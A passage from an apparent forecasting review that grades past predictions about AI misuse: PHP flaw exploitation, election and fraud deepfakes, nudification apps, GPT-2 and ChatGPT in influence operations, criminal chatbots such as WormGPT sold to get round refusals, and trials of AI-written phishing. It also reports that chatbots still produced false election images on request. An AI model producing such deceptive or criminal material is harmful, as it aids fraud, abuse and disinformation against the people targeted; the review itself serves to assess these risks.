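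This is fairly close to what Brumley and colleagues had feared. The attackers had a working exploit two or three days after the patch and used it on unpatched machines. But they may have started from the leak instead of the patch. They also had to tailor the exploit to one make of firewall and combine it with a separate Linux flaw to gain full control, so the work was far from automatic.

The outcome for PHP probably differed from that for WordPress because the PHP flaws were hard to exploit and no working exploit code was public. In late October, the security analyst Sanabria believed that none of the published PHP2Shell exploits worked and that the two teams known to have working ones had kept them private. Whittaker admitted that he had expected an initial wave of mass hacking. He thought that distributing fixes early had probably prevented many break-ins, but that it was also lucky the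 flaws were hard to exploit. His forecast may have failed partly because others who feared the same thing took precautions.

Large hosts could protect huge numbers of websites by updating their own servers. Other PHP users are harder to reach, including owners of home routers, storage devices and office equipment that run PHP. These owners may not know it is there and often depend on the manufacturer for updates. OffSeq listed versions as old as 5.4 as vulnerable, but listed no fixes for versions before 7.4. Whittaker estimated that millions of sites and servers remained unpatched at the end of October.

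Installing the October fix was not enough either. On 19 November PHP's maintainers repaired seven more critical flaws, one of them caused by an incomplete earlier fix for PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a flaw that reopened the same route. By 3 December the debate had turned to whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction, the question Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Only a few dozen break-ins are known, which suggests that the alarm was an overreaction for ordinary websites. For firewalls and other equipment it is too early to tell, because the attackers Dream described were quiet and selective, and victims of such attacks may not notice for months.

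### Grades

| Forecast | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brumley and colleagues (2008): attackers who get a patch first could break into most machines still waiting | Miss | No known mass attack of this kind, though skilled people did turn patches into exploits by hand |
| Errata Security (2008): automating this step will not save attackers much time | Partial hit | Apparently right for years, but with no date |
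| Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019): more bug-finding helps attackers first and defenders later | Open | Nobody has measured where the turning point lies |
| NCSC (2026): a "patch wave" is coming | Partial hit | WordPress and PHP needed urgent updates within months, but the warning had no size or date |
| The PHP Foundation (2026): AI bug-finding tools will become easier to get | Partial hit | A model on sale to the public built a WordPress exploit by July, but the forecast had no date |
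| Whittaker (2026): an initial wave of mass hacking through PHP2Shell | Miss | Millions of attempts, but only a few dozen known successes |
| John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo (2026): attackers could use the firewall method on many other devices | Open | Too recent |

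## Did deepfakes do the harm that was forecast?

Deepfakes are realistic audio, images or video of a person, made or altered with AI. Unlike the tools in the earlier sections, which attack computers, people use deepfakes to deceive or humiliate others. Deepfakes also have honest uses. In 2024 a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his voice to read his typed messages aloud to voters.

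Many of the deepfakes that caused alarm in 2018 came from generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of AI programs trained against each other. The generator produces imitations, such as faces, and the discriminator classifies examples as real or fake. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator is more likely to classify its imitations as real. After many rounds, people may find the imitations hard to distinguish from real recordings.

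From 2018 on, people forecast that deepfakes would swing elections, that criminals would use them to impersonate people for money, and that abusers would use them to make sexual images of people without consent. The election forecast got the most attention and has the least evidence to support it.

### Which harm people warned about most

*Deep Fakes*, by the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018), was the first broad survey of the dangers. It listed two kinds of harm to individuals and organisations, exploitation and sabotage, and nine kinds of harm to society, including the manipulation of elections, damage to diplomacy and the erosion of trust in institutions. The professors knew that pornographers had been among the first users, but they expected deepfakes to spread far beyond pornography. They cited a January 2018 tweet in which the writer Julian Sanchez called the prospect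 of anyone's face in pornography "incredibly creepy", but said his first thought was how much worse fake news would get.

*Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) quotes a prediction published in 2019 that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". The prediction included no date.

Adam Schiff, chairman of the US House intelligence committee, opened a hearing on deepfakes on 13 June 2019 by describing three "nightmarish" scenarios (*National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"*, Schiff, 2019). In them, a foreign state fakes a video of a candidate taking a bribe, a hacker fakes a private conversation between two world leaders, and a troll farm floods social media with machine-written news. He said social media companies needed policies immediately, "not in 2021 after viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections".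 His statement did not mention fraud or sexual abuse.

Counting headings measures attention only crudely, and an intelligence committee naturally concentrates on foreign interference. But the warnings Meneses collected from senators, academics and security companies have much the same emphasis. A retired general who had helped lead US cyber operations called deepfakes "potentially an existential threat". In one poll before the 2020 election, 42% of respondents thought it very or extremely likely that someone would use deepfakes to mislead voters.

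### A bet on two million views

In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. She would win a Manhattan cocktail if the video got more than two million views before anyone debunked it, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018).

Crootof apparently lost, since no known video met the terms. Her forecast is still among the best in this field because it had a date and a threshold that others could check. However, the threshold measured how many people saw a video, not whether it changed anyone's vote.

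The manipulated videos that spread widely at the time were simpler than deepfakes. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* described a clip of the journalist Jim Acosta in which someone had sped up his arm movements to make him look aggressive. In 2019 a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, got millions of views within 48 hours. Schiff, who had warned about deepfakes, called it a "cheap fake", meaning that someone had made it with ordinary editing and no AI.

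Deepfakes played only a minor part in the 2020 US election. Thousands circulated in the year before the vote, but most were pornographic and many others were jokes or art. Several of the political ones were warnings about deepfakes. Phil Ehr, who lost badly in a race for Congress in Florida, ran an advertisement in which a fake version of his opponent praised Barack Obama, and then appeared in person to explain the trick.

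The security company Nisos had predicted this a year ahead. It did not expect deepfakes to be widely used in disinformation campaigns in the near term, including in the 2020 election. Meneses calls this view "a clear minority opinion".

In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after the government released an apparently real video of President Ali Bongo, who had not appeared in public for months. According to Meneses, the soldiers believed the video was fake, and Bongo later confirmed that it was genuine. Chesney and Citron had warned of a related danger, the "liar's dividend", in which a guilty politician can dismiss a real recording because people know that video can be faked.

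### The 78 cases from 2024

By 2024 anyone could make a passable deepfake, and dozens of countries held elections that year. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database that WIRED magazine compiled from those elections. They sorted the cases by whether the maker meant to deceive and estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to produce without AI.

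Of the 78 cases, 39 showed no intent to deceive. Some of these were parodies or chatbot errors, but the largest group was ordinary campaigning, such as translating a candidate's speech into another language. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Of the other 39 cases, which were deceptive, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were attempts at political deception.

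Actors, voice impersonators or photo editors could have made any of the deceptive items for a few hundred dollars or less. In the best-known example, a recorded phone message in January 2024 used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message. Regulators fined the man responsible $6 million, and Biden won the primary easily.

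Kapoor and Narayanan also cited fact-checkers' counts. The News Literacy Project found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in the US election, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. They argue that the expensive part of a disinformation campaign is getting people to see and believe the material, and that AI does little to help with that. The false stories people accept are mostly ones that fit what they already think. According to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, came to a similar view after finding just 27 viral AI-generated items in the 2024 European elections. These items mainly reached people who already agreed with them.

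The 78 cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Journalists assembled the database from incidents people had noticed, so it leaves out successful fakes that nobody exposed and private messages that nobody reported. Another list, from the German Marshall Fund, has 133 entries, though it covers a longer period. The cost comparison is also of little use for judging bulk production, because a few hundred dollars per video becomes a large sum for ten thousand videos. Most importantly, Kapoor and Narayanan did not measure persuasion. They inferred that AI had made little difference from the small number of cases and the cheap alternatives. They had also predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse", so they were partly judging their own prediction.

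Some observers thought the damage was more diffuse. One told NPR (2024) that AI had polluted the information people relied on until they "just started to give up". If so, deepfakes could harm democracy without changing any election result, but nobody has a good measure of this harm.

Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election is the hardest case for the sceptics, but nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result. Two days before the vote, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss buying votes. This was exactly the timing Chesney and Citron had feared, and a legally required media silence made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's by about five percentage points, but the race was already close and Fico's party had led in many polls.

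### Ireland in 2025 and the US midterms in 2026

Ireland had a similar case in October 2025. Days before the presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. She denounced it, broadcasters reported that it was false, and she won with 63% of the vote. In 2018, Chesney and Citron analysed an altered photo of Emma González, a survivor of a school shooting in Florida, and listed three things that limited the harm: the real picture was already in circulation, journalists were paying close attention, and the fake was poor. Fakes have improved since then, but journalists still watch candidates for high office closely, and those candidates can easily reply.

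The US midterms of November 2026 were the first American election in which campaigns openly used AI-generated material on a large scale. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. By September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them, and 69% of the ads carried no notice that they used AI (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) gave the October figures as 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave the final total as $187 million and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the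 ads.

These are minimum counts, because AI use is often hard to spot. They also cover more than deepfakes, since an advertisement counts even if AI produced only a background image. But some of the advertisements were plainly deceptive in the way people had feared. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

The spending doesn't seem to have had much effect. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republicans suffered heavy losses and that their strategists said campaigns were still learning to use the technology. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas and one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won. These results are fairly strong evidence against a large effect, but they can't rule out a small one, because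 nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the fakes, and a national swing against one party would hide a shift of a point or two.

Experiments give a better idea of how deepfakes affect viewers. In autumn 2020, researchers showed 5,724 Americans a simulated Facebook feed. For some people, it included an invented scandal about a politician, presented as a deepfake video, as audio, as text or as a skit by an impersonator. The video was no more deceptive than the other formats, and people were more likely to doubt a scandal that hurt their own party, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. A more recent study at Utah Valley University found that deepfakes could sway opinion as effectively as real media and seemed at least as credible, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real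 media*.

The two results are compatible because a deepfake can persuade about as well as a real video and still add little to what a liar could already do with text. However, the 2020 experiment used older technology, and viewers in an experiment have no opponent or journalist telling them that the video is fake.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Meneses thinks warnings about deepfakes deterred people from using them, at least in 2020. Early that year, Facebook and Twitter announced rules against misleading synthetic video. A new California law prohibited people from maliciously distributing deceptive recordings of a candidate within 60 days of an election, and Texas passed a law as well. Voters and journalists had heard so much about deepfakes that a forger could expect quick exposure. Paul Barrett of New York University had ranked deepfakes first among his disinformation predictions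 for 2020, and he too later suggested that the warnings might have deterred people.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for 2020 fits other explanations equally well. Neither Facebook nor Twitter appears to have used its new rule during the campaign, and the winning program in Facebook's detection contest missed more than a third of the deepfakes. The technology was also difficult to use. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, deepfakes were still not realistic or accessible enough for political disinformation by the 2022 midterms. Meneses himself lists technical difficulty among his four reasons, and it had little to do with anyone's warnings. Propagandists also didn't need deepfakes, because they could get millions of views by slowing down a video of Pelosi.

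By 2026 the technical obstacle was gone and the other barriers were incomplete. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections before the 2024 vote, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, but there was still no federal law in November 2026, according to Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*. Many state laws apply only to campaigns and not to social media users, and labels may not stop people from believing a false advertisement, according to The Express Tribune (2026). AI companies set up special teams for the election, according to Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*. But when the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and October, some still made false election images on request, and most could not recognise AI-generated media, including their own, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs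 Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

If rules and technical barriers had been the main thing preventing harm from political deepfakes, the harm should have become visible as those restraints weakened. Use rose enormously with no clear effect on election results, which suggests that the deepfakes were never as persuasive as people feared. The argument that prevention worked is still somewhat plausible for secret forgeries, because most of the 2026 advertisements came from known sponsors who could expect complaints and lawsuits if they went too far. Some people who would have released an anonymous fake on the eve of the vote may have decided against it, and nobody can count them.

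### Fraud

In 2019 criminals imitated an executive's voice on the phone and persuaded the head of a British energy company to send them about €220,000. This was one of the first publicly documented cases of deepfake fraud. Soon after, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, judged the financial threat low for now and found that experts disagreed widely about how much it would grow.

In the most famous case, in January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, apparently made from public recordings. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million)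 and discovered the fraud only when he contacted head office.

The criminals had to convince one man, briefly, with nobody else there to point out a mistake, and the video defeated the check that had been protecting him. So the argument that cheap fakes work just as well, though persuasive for elections, is much weaker here. An actor could have imitated Biden in a recorded message, but few actors could pass for a whole group of a man's colleagues on a live video call. Kapoor and Narayanan also made an exception for scams, noting that a more sophisticated video could be more convincing.

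The scale of the losses is less certain. The best official figure is from the FBI's complaint centre, which counted about 22,000 AI-related complaints in 2025, the latest year with annual totals. Those complaints involved losses of nearly $900 million, roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion lost to all internet crime. The true share could be higher, because victims often don't realise that a voice was fake or never report the crime. But losses from deepfakes alone may be much lower, because the figure covers AI of every kind, including chatbots that write messages and bogus investments that merely advertise AI.

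Most of the much larger figures in circulation are projections by companies with something to sell. The consultancy Deloitte, which advises banks on fraud, estimated in 2024 that generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The $12.3 billion is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2023, most of which had nothing to do with AI, so the estimate is not a forecast of deepfake losses, though people often repeat it as one. Steady growth to $40 billion would put losses at about $22 billion in 2025, and actual total losses are roughly on that path. But victims connected only a small share of those losses with AI, which suggests that other things explain most of the rise.

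### Sexual abuse

Sexual abuse was the one harm already happening when the warnings began. In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection, found 14,678 deepfake videos online. It classified 96% of them as pornography made without consent, and the people in them were almost all women. That percentage shows what deepfake videos were mostly for, not how many people they had harmed. The search covered public websites, so it would have missed videos that people exchanged privately.

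Surveys are a better guide to prevalence. In a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, published in 2024 by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share fake sexual images of them. In early 2026 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated from surveys in eleven countries that at least 1.2 million children had been victims in the past year. The true numbers may well be higher, because some victims may be unwilling to disclose what happened and others may not know that the images exist.

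The abuse also became much easier to commit. Early deepfakes required many pictures of the victim, some technical knowledge and hours of computing, so makers concentrated on celebrities. "Nudification" apps need only one ordinary photo and produce a fake nude in moments. Schoolchildren have used them on classmates. Of all the tools discussed so far, these apps come closest to confirming the old fear about script kiddies. The images can humiliate the victim or help someone blackmail her even when viewers know they are fake.

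Laws have been slower to work against pornographic deepfakes. California's 2020 election law took effect alongside one that let victims of pornographic deepfakes sue, yet these multiplied while political deepfakes stayed rare. This is another reason to doubt that legislation kept political deepfakes rare, although a state law could do little about anonymous makers abroad. In 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish pornographic deepfakes. An EU ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, about eight years after the first warnings, and it is too early to tell whether it works.

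### Grades

The first three rows grade the main forecasts, and the others grade more specific claims.

| Forecast | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chesney and Citron (2018–19): deepfakes will tip elections sooner or later | Miss | No measurable effect on any result so far, though Slovakia is disputed and they gave no date |
| Chesney and Citron (2018): people and businesses will face new forms of exploitation, here graded for fraud | Partial hit | Criminals have stolen large sums, but the forecast had no size or date |
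| Chesney and Citron (2018): the same forecast, graded for sexual abuse | Partial hit | Surveys suggest that victims number in the millions, but the forecast had no size or date and the abuse had already begun |
| Crootof (2018): a political deepfake passes two million views by the end of the year | Miss | No known video did |
| Schiff (2019): deepfakes will pollute the 2020 elections unless companies act | Open | Companies did adopt rules, so nobody can test the warning |
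| Nisos (2019): no widespread use in disinformation through the 2020 election | Hit | Deepfakes played a very minor part |
| Kapoor and Narayanan (before 2024): AI will not cause a misinformation apocalypse | Partial hit | Apparently right about elections so far, but with no date |
| Deloitte (2024): US fraud losses could reach $40 billion by 2027 with the help of AI | Open | The date has not arrived, and AI's share is uncertain |

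## Were the warnings about GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT right?

Warnings about AI-written text began about a year after those about deepfakes and described a similar future, in which anyone could produce propaganda and fraud cheaply. The text comes from language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and write by predicting one word after another.

### GPT-2's nine-month release

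In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible misuses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI said it could imagine these uses but did not say how likely they were or when they might happen. GPT-2 was unreliable and sometimes described fires burning under water. Even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half its attempts were reasonable.

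OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version, so that people could look for misuse before each larger release. The versions had 124 million parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In August OpenAI said that misuse of the third version could still change its plans. It knew that other researchers could build an equivalent, so it hoped mainly to gain time for discussion. The day after the February announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the full model, though its author did not claim to know the right answer.

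By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for this and no actual cases. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the August version 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by adapting GPT-2 to write white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda.

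OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. For example, if the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in a hundred came from a machine, then among 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495.

OpenAI published its finding of no misuse along with the full GPT-2 model, so the finding could only cover the smaller versions and is weaker than it looks. Still, nobody seems to have publicly traced a notable campaign to GPT-2 since then.

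### The 2021 test of automated disinformation

GPT-3 followed in 2020 and wrote much better. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got free access from OpenAI and tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* reported these results in 2021:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
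| Turn a headline into a story | Good, and more consistent after extra training |
| Rewrite a news article from a different viewpoint | Reasonable, in a small test |
| Invent conspiracy theories like those of QAnon, an American movement | Easily matched the style, but the effect on followers was unknown |
| Write messages aimed at particular ethnic or religious groups | Credible within minutes with human help, but with racist stereotypes |
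| Change readers' opinions | Survey answers shifted |

In the last test, people read five short messages about sanctions on China, written by GPT-3 and selected by the researchers. The share who opposed sanctions doubled. The result applies only to people who read the messages as part of a survey.

CSET forecast that GPT-3 would help people in disinformation campaigns write decent messages on a much larger scale, but would not replace all of them. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted CSET's view that no existing system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US election. CSET also said it was plausible, but not inevitable, that automated messages would flood the internet. It recommended targeting fake accounts and other means of distribution because machine-written text would be so hard to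 identify.

A later study, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), listed the arrival of easy-to-use text generators as a critical unknown, because they would let propagandists without technical training use language models. ChatGPT had come out about six weeks before the study.

### What propagandists did with ChatGPT

In May 2024 OpenAI described several covert campaigns that had used its models. All of them mixed AI-written material with other content. Ben Nimmo, who investigated them for OpenAI, told NPR that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but didn't help with their main problem, which was getting material in front of people credibly. CSET's advice to concentrate on distribution therefore looks sound.

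Most of the campaigns that OpenAI has exposed reached few people. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few campaigns rise above a one or two. One that did was a supposed think tank, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026. It praised Russia with a "sovereignty index" and published misattributed academic work, and it reached the low end of level three, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

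In October 2026 OpenAI rated a Russian influence campaign that used ChatGPT a five and an Iranian one a four, the first campaigns it had considered high-impact. The Russian campaign ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. It also spread fake recordings, including one in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

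These campaigns succeeded mainly through methods that predate AI. Employees rather than ChatGPT wrote most of the Russian centre's material. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that stories planted in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts. The Iranians also generated batches of social media comments, the kind of work that language models make easiest, but hardly anyone responded. OpenAI thought the two campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

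The ratings measure reach, so even a five doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. OpenAI also sees only people who use its own products, and a propagandist can run a freely available model on a private computer without any company noticing. A flood of automated posts should still have been visible on social media, whichever model produced it. A campaign that joined a real argument would be harder to notice. According to OpenAI, Chinese accounts tried this in 2026 with comments blaming data centres for high electricity prices.

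### Did ChatGPT get the credit for an attack?

In January 2023 the polling company OnePoll surveyed 1,500 people in charge of IT in North America, Britain and Australia for BlackBerry, which sold AI-based security products. BlackBerry's *ChatGPT May Already Be Used in Nation State Cyberattacks* (2023) reported that 51% of them predicted "a successful cyberattack credited to ChatGPT within the year". BlackBerry's *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT-Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* (2023) reported that 78% expected one within two years. These percentages are shares of respondents and don't measure how likely each respondent thought an attack was.

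Whether the prediction came true depends on what "credited" means, which the survey didn't define. In November 2023 criminals locked the systems of a company in Hangzhou, China, and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency. According to Chinese state media, the four suspects admitted that they had used ChatGPT to improve their ransomware. This case fits the survey's wording and happened within the year, but ChatGPT contributed to only part of the attack, since the suspects also scanned for weaknesses, broke in and demanded the ransom.

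Most respondents probably meant something bigger, and there is little evidence of it from that period. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models for research, translation and help with code. Microsoft said it had not found any significant attacks that used the models. In January 2025 Google similarly reported that its own model, Gemini, had made government-backed hackers more productive but had not given them new abilities.

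Later disclosures were more serious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and noted that attackers increasingly combined models from several companies. In November 2025, after the survey's two-year deadline had passed, Google described malware that queried a language model while running.

The respondents' views on foreign states' use of ChatGPT have held up better. Of those surveyed, 71% thought foreign states were probably already using it maliciously. The 2024 disclosures confirmed that states did so, but not that they had started by January 2023.

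### WormGPT and other criminal chatbots

ChatGPT refuses many requests for help with crime, so in 2023 criminals began selling chatbots that supposedly would not. The seller of the best known, WormGPT, promised "anyone access to malicious activity without ever leaving the comfort of their home" and charged €500 to €5,000 for a licence, according to Krebs on Security (2023). The seller of a rival, FraudGPT, claimed it could write undetectable malware, but some researchers doubted either product was genuine (Loeb & Loeb, *Cybercriminals Now Touting Criminal Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

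The email security company SlashNext asked WormGPT to write an email pressuring an account manager into paying a fake invoice. SlashNext called the result "remarkably persuasive", according to The Record's *By criminals, for criminals*, but did not send it to anyone. The company also had an interest in selling protection from such emails.

*Malla* (2024) examined listings on nine underground marketplaces and found that criminal services based on language models were becoming more common. But criminals seem to have been more interested in ordinary chatbots. On Dread, a forum where fraudsters trade advice, *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) counted 375 mentions of ChatGPT and only 109 of WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar products combined. Mentions don't prove use, but a product that let anyone commit crimes from home should have attracted more discussion.

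Criminals who use AI often add it to an existing business. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found people on cybercrime forums using AI in romance scams and similar deceptions to handle more victims at once. Many apparently still relied on the ready-made packs of messages and pictures that such scammers had used before AI.

### Did AI make phishing worse?

Better phishing was the most common fear in BlackBerry's survey. If ChatGPT had caused a surge in phishing, it should appear in the records of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that counts phishing websites. The group recorded about 2.8 million phishing attacks in 2021, 4.7 million in 2022, just under 5 million in 2023 and 3.8 million in 2024. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so nearly all of the increase came before its release. These figures count fake sites, so they don't show how many emails criminals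 sent or how convincing the emails were.

Controlled trials are more informative about quality. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) sent 112 volunteers emails written by GPT, by people following expert rules for exploiting human biases, or by both together. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested emails tailored to each recipient, including some that AI produced without human help. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) used text messages and asked people whether they would click, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of the other two.

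| Trial | Generic phishing | Written by people | Written by AI | AI and people together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, 2023 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
| Emails, 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Text messages, 2024 | Not tested | 21% | 28% | Not tested |

In 2023, AI-written emails did worse than emails written by experts, but in the 2024 email trial they did equally well. The AI-written text messages were compared with messages by students, not experts, and even then the AI's lead was uncertain. The trials used different people and methods, so they suggest rapid improvement but don't measure it exactly.

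Since AI only matched the experts, it mainly reduces the work a skilled criminal has to put into each email. Someone who writes 20 tailored emails a day would get about 11 clicks at a 54% click rate, while a program that sends 2,000 would get about 1,080. Spam filters would stop many of these emails, and a click doesn't always lead to a stolen password. A beginner who could previously write only generic phishing gains more, because AI would raise his click rate from 12% to 54%.

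There is little evidence on whether this happens in real attacks, partly because a realistic test would mean deceiving people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) therefore asked volunteers how suspicious the emails looked, rather than measuring how well the emails worked on their targets.

### The NCSC's forecast, line by line

The NCSC's January 2024 assessment attached probability terms to many of its judgements, not only the headline one. British intelligence analysts use "almost certain" for 95% or more, "highly likely" for 80–90%, "likely" for 55–75% and "unlikely" for 25–35%. These are the main judgements in NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*:

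| Judgement | Term | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the number and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Open | Nobody has isolated AI's share |
| Until 2025, the threat comes from improved versions of existing methods | None | Hit | This describes the known cases |
| AI makes reconnaissance and social engineering (tricking people) more effective and efficient | Almost certain | Partial hit | Trials support it for phishing, but it had no size |
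| Sophisticated uses stay with groups that have expertise, resources and good training data | Highly likely | Miss | In 2025 a criminal extorted at least 17 organisations with an ordinary commercial model |
| The most advanced uses arrive before 2025 | Unlikely | Hit | The first known intrusions run largely by AI came in 2025 |
| Faster analysis of stolen data makes attacks on Britain more damaging | Almost certain | Open | Nobody has measured this |
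| Easier access for novices adds to ransomware | Likely | Open | Nobody knows how many break-ins novices owed to AI |
| Only capable groups get help with malware and exploits | Highly likely | Miss | In 2025 an unskilled seller of ransomware depended on AI to write it |
| Criminals and states can buy better AI tools | Almost certain | Partial hit | Such tools were on sale, but the forecast had no size or end date |
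| AI makes it harder to patch flaws before attackers use them | Highly likely | Open | Time-to-exploit fell, but AI's part in this is unknown |

The NCSC was most accurate about the kind of change to expect and least accurate about who would benefit. It thought attackers would need good data to train their own AI, but general models from commercial companies turned out to be enough for some serious crimes. In its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open models, though it still thought only the most capable states could get the full benefit.

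The 2024 assessment also contradicted itself. Its text said that any help with malware and exploits would probably go only to groups that were already capable, but its table of expected gains listed a "moderate uplift" in that area for novices and only a "minimal" one for organised crime groups. The table was closer to what happened. Its highest rating was for novices' phishing, which also fits the trials well.

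Five of the judgements had a probability term and a reasonably clear outcome, so we can calculate a Brier score for them. Using the middle of each probability range, the NCSC scores about 0.61, which is worse than the 0.50 it would have got by saying 50% every time. The two misses account for nearly all of that score. If a more generous grader treated a few criminals in 2025 as exceptions and counted both judgements as correct, the score would fall to about 0.05, which is excellent.

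The NCSC's most important forecast was that AI would increase the number and impact of attacks. It is still unclear whether this was right, partly because the NCSC proposed a poor test. It said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI, but other causes, such as more profitable ransomware, could have the same effect. Later in 2024, the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* stated that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. It presented the forecast as fact, in almost the same words, and gave no figures to support it.

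### Grades

| Forecast | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2019): people could misuse GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and phishing | Miss | No measurable effect from GPT-2 itself |
| OpenAI (2019): text generators make fake content and disinformation cheaper | Partial hit | Right, but with no size or date |
| CSET (2021): language models help propagandists write more without replacing them | Partial hit | This describes the campaigns OpenAI exposed, but the forecast had no date |
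| CSET (2021): automated messages could flood the internet | Open | "Plausible but not inevitable" fits any outcome |
| BlackBerry's respondents (2023): a successful attack credited to ChatGPT within a year | Partial hit | One small case fits the wording, but ChatGPT only helped |
| WormGPT's seller (2023): anyone can commit cybercrime with it | Miss | No measurable effect, and criminals discussed ChatGPT more |

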